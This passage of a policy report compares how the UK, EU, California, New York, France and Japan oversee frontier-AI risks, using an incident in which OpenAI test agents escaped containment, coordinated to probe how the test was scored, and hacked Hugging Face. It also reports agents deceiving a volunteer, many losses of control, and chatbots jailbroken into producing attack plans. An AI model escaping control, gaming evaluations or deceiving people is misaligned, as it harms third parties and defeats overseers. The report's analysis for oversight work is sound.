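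The attack was not catastrophic misuse, because nobody had tried to misuse a model, and it did not look much like a consumer harm either. Testing before release would not have helped with the unreleased model, which OpenAI said was a research prototype it never intended to release. The UK institute had already measured GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, the institute also said that week that a model had tried to hack the institute's own testing systems. The institute therefore had good evidence of the danger but could not see what was happening inside OpenAI.

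It was also unclear which law applied. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) considers the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the FTC's rules and new legislation, and suggests that existing law may offer no clear answer. The Act's main offences require a person to have intended to gain unauthorised access. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clem Delangue, said his staff strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

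The White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Many other officials became involved, besides the FTC with its later subpoenas:

- On 23 July, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.
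- On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).
- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself on escaping its controls, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August.
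- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

A kill switch would have had limited use here because OpenAI had to notice the attack before it could stop it. The official responses also began only after the two companies told the public.

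Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, carried out the most detailed independent investigation, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents had joined the attack, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the solutions. The researchers could correct OpenAI's account only because the company let them in, and it could redact their report. They wrote that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

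### California turns to older law

California already had a law on frontier models, SB 53, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it by covering models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

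OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have covered the agent in the UK institute's July tests that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, because that agent was trying to deceive a person rather than obtain confidential information.

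Without waiting for an amendment, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's unfair-competition law and its public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the community. He thereby avoids the main obstacle in computer-crime law, which is proving that someone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs of trouble for weeks, and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

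According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a state law-enforcement office obtained the kind of near-miss count that a security body needs and neither institute can demand. But the office's legal powers had limits. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

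No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI said an earlier lawsuit over the attack was without merit.

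If California wins, a judge may have to decide what counts as adequate containment of an AI agent. The UK institute knows a good deal about containment, partly from its own mistakes in July, but it has no formal role in an American lawsuit.

### Attack plans from consumer chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found a weakness in public chatbots without the developers' help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced a workable plan in under 12 hours. All four had safeguards that reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

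ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were 47%, so the result rules out only a low rate. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and said the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That time saving is plausible, but GAO had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift.

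Whether an attacker can get a harmful answer matters more here than how often safeguards work, because an attacker can ignore 299 failures if one answer is good enough. The companies had a fair point that their safeguards often worked. One told GAO that about a third of the investigators' 300-odd prompts had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and the rest suggestions of something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained what they were after, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

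GAO could not make the companies change anything. It addressed its report to Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, and made no recommendations. It gave the companies its findings if they asked, and all four said their products had improved since the tests. The public waited about seven months for the results, long enough for developers to replace their models.

It is also unclear which federal body should follow up. The US center's list of risks does not mention bombs or guns, although American law counts any bomb as a weapon of mass destruction. The center's TRAINS Taskforce covers critical infrastructure, so it has a reason to look into the grid scenario.

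Police often learn what someone asked a chatbot only after an attack. Investigators found that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had consulted ChatGPT, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The family of a child wounded in a 2026 mass shooting in Canada has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the shooting.

### Unskilled hackers and the criminal law

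Executive Order 14409 created early access and a classified threshold for the models best at hacking. Section 4 of the order relies on prosecution to deal with people who hack with AI. It creates no new offence. Instead, the White House told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, or to commit another crime while doing so. The section covers a teenager with a chatbot as well as an expert.

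GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to attack many targets. The attacker used stolen login details to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. GAO took the case from industry reports, so industry found out first. Each AI company could close the attacker's account, and prosecutors could bring charges if they could identify and arrest the attacker. GAO's summary mentions no arrest.

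The rest of the order would have done little to prevent this attack. The attacker did not need a frontier model, so the threshold for early access would not have mattered. The order's clearinghouse finds and repairs software flaws, but a weak password is not something a software company can patch. The most relevant provision directs the government to make security tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks, where turning on a second login step might do more good than access to an advanced model.

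Prosecution can deter people who expect to be caught, but it works poorly against an attacker in a country that will not hand over suspects. Relying on it also leaves nobody clearly responsible for noticing when many small break-ins begin to look like a more serious campaign.

### Reasons for a strict division

A narrow remit keeps common crimes from crowding out work on rare threats. If an institute dealt with every crime committed with AI, fraud alone could take up all its time. The February break-ins support this argument, because the victims needed basic security advice, which an ordinary security adviser can give at least as well as an expert in frontier models. The UK institute can study fraud and keep its focus if a small team does the research and the police handle the cases. But a focus strictly on misuse would have been a mistake in the Hugging Face attack, which showed, as OpenAI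 acknowledged, that the hacking abilities measured in tests also worked in the real world.

None of the four cases depended on weapons designs or intelligence, which there is good reason to keep within a small group. GAO handled dangerous results by withholding its prompts and technical details, hiding which chatbot had produced which plan, and publishing the rest. Secrecy after the Hugging Face attack could have done real harm, because OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners needed to know. The child abuse research needs tight control because possessing the images is itself a crime.

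The shortage of experts is the best argument for separation, but it applies to fewer people than it first seems. The scarce experts are those who can run a frontier model at its full strength and work out from its records why it acted as it did. Only three researchers carried out METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. There are so few such people that regulators would probably do better to borrow them from the institutes than to hire rival teams. Other work needs skills that AI has not made scarce. GAO's investigators needed a bomb squad commander to check their results, and someone studying fraud needs to understand banks.

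### Reasons against it

The same safeguards often protect against both small and large misuse, so a jailbreak that a fraudster finds may also work for a bomber. GAO's success with common techniques is therefore also a reason for concern about misuse other than bomb-making. This argument does not apply to the OpenAI test, because the company had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

Safeguards can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model whose inconsistent refusals the US center had described a week earlier. Anyone who sets a filter with only the worst case in mind may miss this problem, so developers need to hear from ordinary security teams as well as weapons experts.

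Everyday cases can also give early warning. Fraudsters and unskilled hackers make far more attempts than terrorists do, so they are likely to find new weaknesses first. The more than 80 incidents that California describes are even better evidence of this. A single loss of control might be a freak event, but an analyst could look for patterns across 80, such as a type of test that repeatedly goes wrong. A body that received only reports of catastrophes would not have seen any of these incidents.

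Opponents of strict division also warn that no agency will be responsible for harms that fall between the two kinds of body. The gap in the Hugging Face case was more specific, because nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for checking its internal tests beforehand, though many officials demanded answers afterwards. GAO's finding fits the warning better, because no agency had a clear duty to repeat the tests once the companies said they had fixed the problem.

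Overall, the four cases support dividing the work between the two kinds of body much more than they support keeping their information separate. A weapons expert need not investigate toll-road scams, but should be able to learn that scammers have found a new way past a model's safeguards.

### Who tells whom?

Information moves most reliably from the institutes to the developers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI update, describes the UK institute testing safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to tools that the public does not have. OpenAI can quickly repair a weakness that the institute reports, but a competitor with the same weakness may not hear about it.

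Developers disclose some misuse in threat reports, which describe accounts they have caught. In a September 2026 report cited by ABC News, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Police and institutes can study real cases in these reports, but each company decides what to include and sees only its own users. The unskilled attacker of February used several services, so probably no single developer saw the whole campaign.

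Victims can go to the police, as Hugging Face did. In the United States they may also want to warn CISA, the federal cyber agency. However, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said staff cuts had made it harder to know whom to tell. Several experts GAO consulted on AI and cyber security also named poor data sharing as a major problem.

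*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that AI developers have no federal duty to report on their internal models or on incidents, including accidents inside the company. The White House's August framework did not create such a duty. Axios reported that the final version had no process for public incident reporting, and that company representatives had to rely largely on memory because the White House did not let them photograph it. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack names security firms, researchers and affected companies among its contacts but no government agency, though the company may have told one privately.

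METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens across the major AI companies. But unless the law requires companies to share their logs, a careless company could withhold its most worrying incidents.

The regulators and the institutes also have trouble sharing information. The FTC generally has to keep subpoenaed documents confidential. It may share them with other law-enforcement agencies, but the US center is not one. The institutes promise developers confidentiality in return for early access. The UK institute might learn in a private test that a chatbot's filters are weak while Ofcom is investigating the same company, and there seems to be no public rule on whether the institute may tell Ofcom.

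## Do other governments divide the work in the same way?

The European Union has assigned catastrophic risk to a civilian regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which has the legal powers that the UK institute lacks. California and New York have also passed laws, but these mainly require developers to report risks and incidents. The French and Japanese institutes test and advise but have no powers over developers. France's institute is closely tied to national security, while Japan's has a much wider remit.

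### The EU's AI Office

The Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control among the risks. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are closer to the subjects that Kyle kept out of the UK institute. In the EU, "large-scale" can therefore mean a single disaster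 or a lesser harm to a great many people.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office can use in turn:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents, such as a developer's reports on a model.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or if its scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including the source code.
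3. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to obey the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

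The Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which it calls the "first tool of choice". The European Commission says the Office may use its formal powers if those discussions fall short. If a developer promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. The UK institute also relies on discussion, but it can't hold a developer to what was agreed.

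Before August, European officials, like the British, depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said at the time that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Office had its full powers.

### Everyday harm in the EU

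Each EU country has its own data-protection authority, which can fine companies up to 4% of their turnover. National authorities also enforce much of the AI Act. But the AI Office enforces the Act's bans and its rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes when one company supplies both the AI system and the model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

As a result, the Office also deals with some everyday misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Grok runs on xAI's own models, so the Office would presumably enforce the ban against it. The Office could then examine both whether Grok produces fake nudes and whether it helps with nerve agents, while national authorities dealt with the misuse of personal data. In Britain, two regulators are handling the Grok case, and the institute covers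 nerve agents.

Because the work is combined, the body responsible for catastrophic risk also receives everyday complaints. Anyone can complain to the Office about an AI system it supervises, and staff of AI companies can report violations through a secure whistleblower channel.

However, the Office has few people for this work. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, which is less than half the number of technical staff at the UK institute. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

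The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission convened on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, had investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI's offices. But panel members have other jobs and cannot replace a permanent team of testers.

### Can the Office investigate a failed test?

The first serious trial of these powers concerns the attack on Hugging Face and three break-ins by an Anthropic model, all during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

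Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research in two paragraphs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover testing.

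The Commission takes a broader view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers of advanced models must manage their risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Bloomberg's sources likewise thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. So the Commission presumably does not think testing is wholly exempt.

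In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before the break-ins, Pistillo (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the provisions. On his reading, the exemption covers a model while its developer is still building and testing it. Once the developer's own staff start using the model for their work, the Act applies, unless scientific research is the model's only purpose. Pistillo bases this on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". He treats the question as open, and the definition supports his reading less well when the staff using the model are outside the Union, in San Francisco.

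The Commission's case is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Sol is a product, so OpenAI already had to manage its risks, and a dangerous test of it could breach that duty. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the attack. Andrš argues that even models like this may fall under the Act. But if the research exemption is to have any effect, it should cover at least some prototypes.

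Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing "in real world conditions". This does not seem to cover an agent that attacked a real company, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the underlying problem is that the AI Act regulates products, so its main concepts concern putting something on the market. This suits a faulty toy, which can hurt a child only after someone has sold it, but an AI agent can attack a hospital while its developer is still deciding whether to sell it.

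### National security stays with member states

The Office can judge whether a commercial model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it cannot take over the work of national intelligence services. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' national-security powers untouched, and the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each state. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells one system to both an army and the public, the Act applies to the public version.

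A post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security, which the Act exempts, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it does not exempt. An attack on a power grid, for example, could fall under both.

The more important limit is that the EU has no intelligence service that can recruit informants or intercept messages, so it depends on what its members choose to share. The treaties allow a state to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. French intelligence, for example, would not have to tell the Office what it knew about a terrorist group's chemical weapons. The experts on the panel sign confidentiality declarations to protect companies' secrets, but signing one does not entitle anyone to see government secrets.

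Cyber security is partly an exception, because companies and civilian agencies know a lot about attacks. Eunews (2026) reported that the Commission adopted an action plan on AI and cyber security on 7 July. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, the commissioner said the urgency was partly due to cost, because a major software flaw can sell for over €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model needs only computing power to find one.

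### What the EU gains and loses

The main gain is that a developer who refuses, as some refused the UK institute, risks a fine. The Office can also ask for records that nobody would volunteer, such as logs of earlier escapes. A company that disagrees can go to the EU's Court of Justice and argue from a published law. Developers in the United States don't have that advantage when the NSA reviews a model under a secret threshold.

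But legal procedure takes time. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises large online platforms. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. The Commission can, however, ask for information much sooner.

Removing a model from the European market is also a weak defence against catastrophe. The developer might lose a lot of money, but a terrorist elsewhere could keep using the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. He suggested requirements aimed at the dangerous activity itself, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

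Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. His view is persuasive for accidents inside companies, where the Office mostly needs records and people who can read them. It is less persuasive for biological and chemical weapons, because more money would buy better tests but wouldn't give the Office a right to see intelligence.

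### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in California on 1 January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
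- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyber attack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude most everyday harm. If fraudsters used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The second condition also excludes some misuse that this report counts as catastrophic. A hacker who directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network would be providing the human oversight, so the attack might not qualify even if many patients died.

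California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Pistillo notes that SB 53 explicitly includes risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which the EU's AI Act does not. Developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

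The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, but this reporting requirement failed in the Hugging Face case. A loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company and injures nobody can therefore do a lot of damage without triggering a report. Most near misses like those the attorney general says he uncovered at OpenAI would also go unreported.

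New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025. She placed a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That department already requires banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has more experience getting reluctant companies to report than an emergency-services office does.

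| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
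| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can order a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The American penalties are tiny for the companies concerned, so a developer might rationally pay $1 million to avoid an embarrassing report, though hiding the information would also risk a lawsuit and the loss of customers' trust. Neither state can demand a model for testing under these laws, so officials have to judge most reports from the developer's own evidence.

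The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has not passed a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Such a statute could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. California allowed for a federal system by letting its emergency office accept reports under equivalent federal rules.

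### France and Japan

France created its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, oversees it together with the economy ministry's business directorate. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the national cyber security agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital services. INESIA is not a separate legal body.

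This puts France closer than the EU as a whole to having a separate track, because the officials who oversee INESIA also handle state secrets. But INESIA also supports regulation and tests whether AI products perform reliably, and PEReN links it directly to the regulators who deal with everyday harm, while the UK institute has no comparable partner. INESIA cannot fine a developer or demand its model, so France depends on the AI Office for both. INESIA and the Office could complement each other well if French officials were willing to use secret knowledge to write questions that the Office could ask a developer.

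Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is linked to the economy ministry. The institute's guide to evaluating AI, published that September, covers dangerous uses and security as well as fairness, privacy, misinformation and whether users can understand a system's output. A company can use it to check an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Japan's 2025 law on AI sets no penalties for developers, so the institute relies on persuasion for all these harms. Its wide remit avoids the awkward boundary that Britain drew between fraud and bias, but a small institute that advises on so many harms has less time for difficult weapons-related tests.

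### The international network

The British, American, French and Japanese institutes and the AI Office all belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

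Officially, the network changed its name to better describe its members' focus on the science of evaluation. The new name also dropped "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their names, and "institutes", which had never suited the AI Office. A government that disliked the politics of AI safety could more easily stay in a network about measurement.

Much of the members' joint work was already measurement. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, they tested AI agents in several languages. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber attacks, so the exercise covered both everyday and catastrophic risks. Christoph reports that the members are now developing common approaches to evaluation methods and documentation.

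Common methods would help because differences in test settings, such as token limits, make scores hard to compare. If the members agreed on those settings, the AI Office could use a British cyber result without repeating the test. Britain may find it harder to use the Office's results, since the Office has to protect confidential information it obtains under legal compulsion. The network can't order anyone to share a model or a finding. It is also an unlikely place to discuss how a particular group is trying to build a weapon, because its members include countries that don't normally exchange intelligence with one another.
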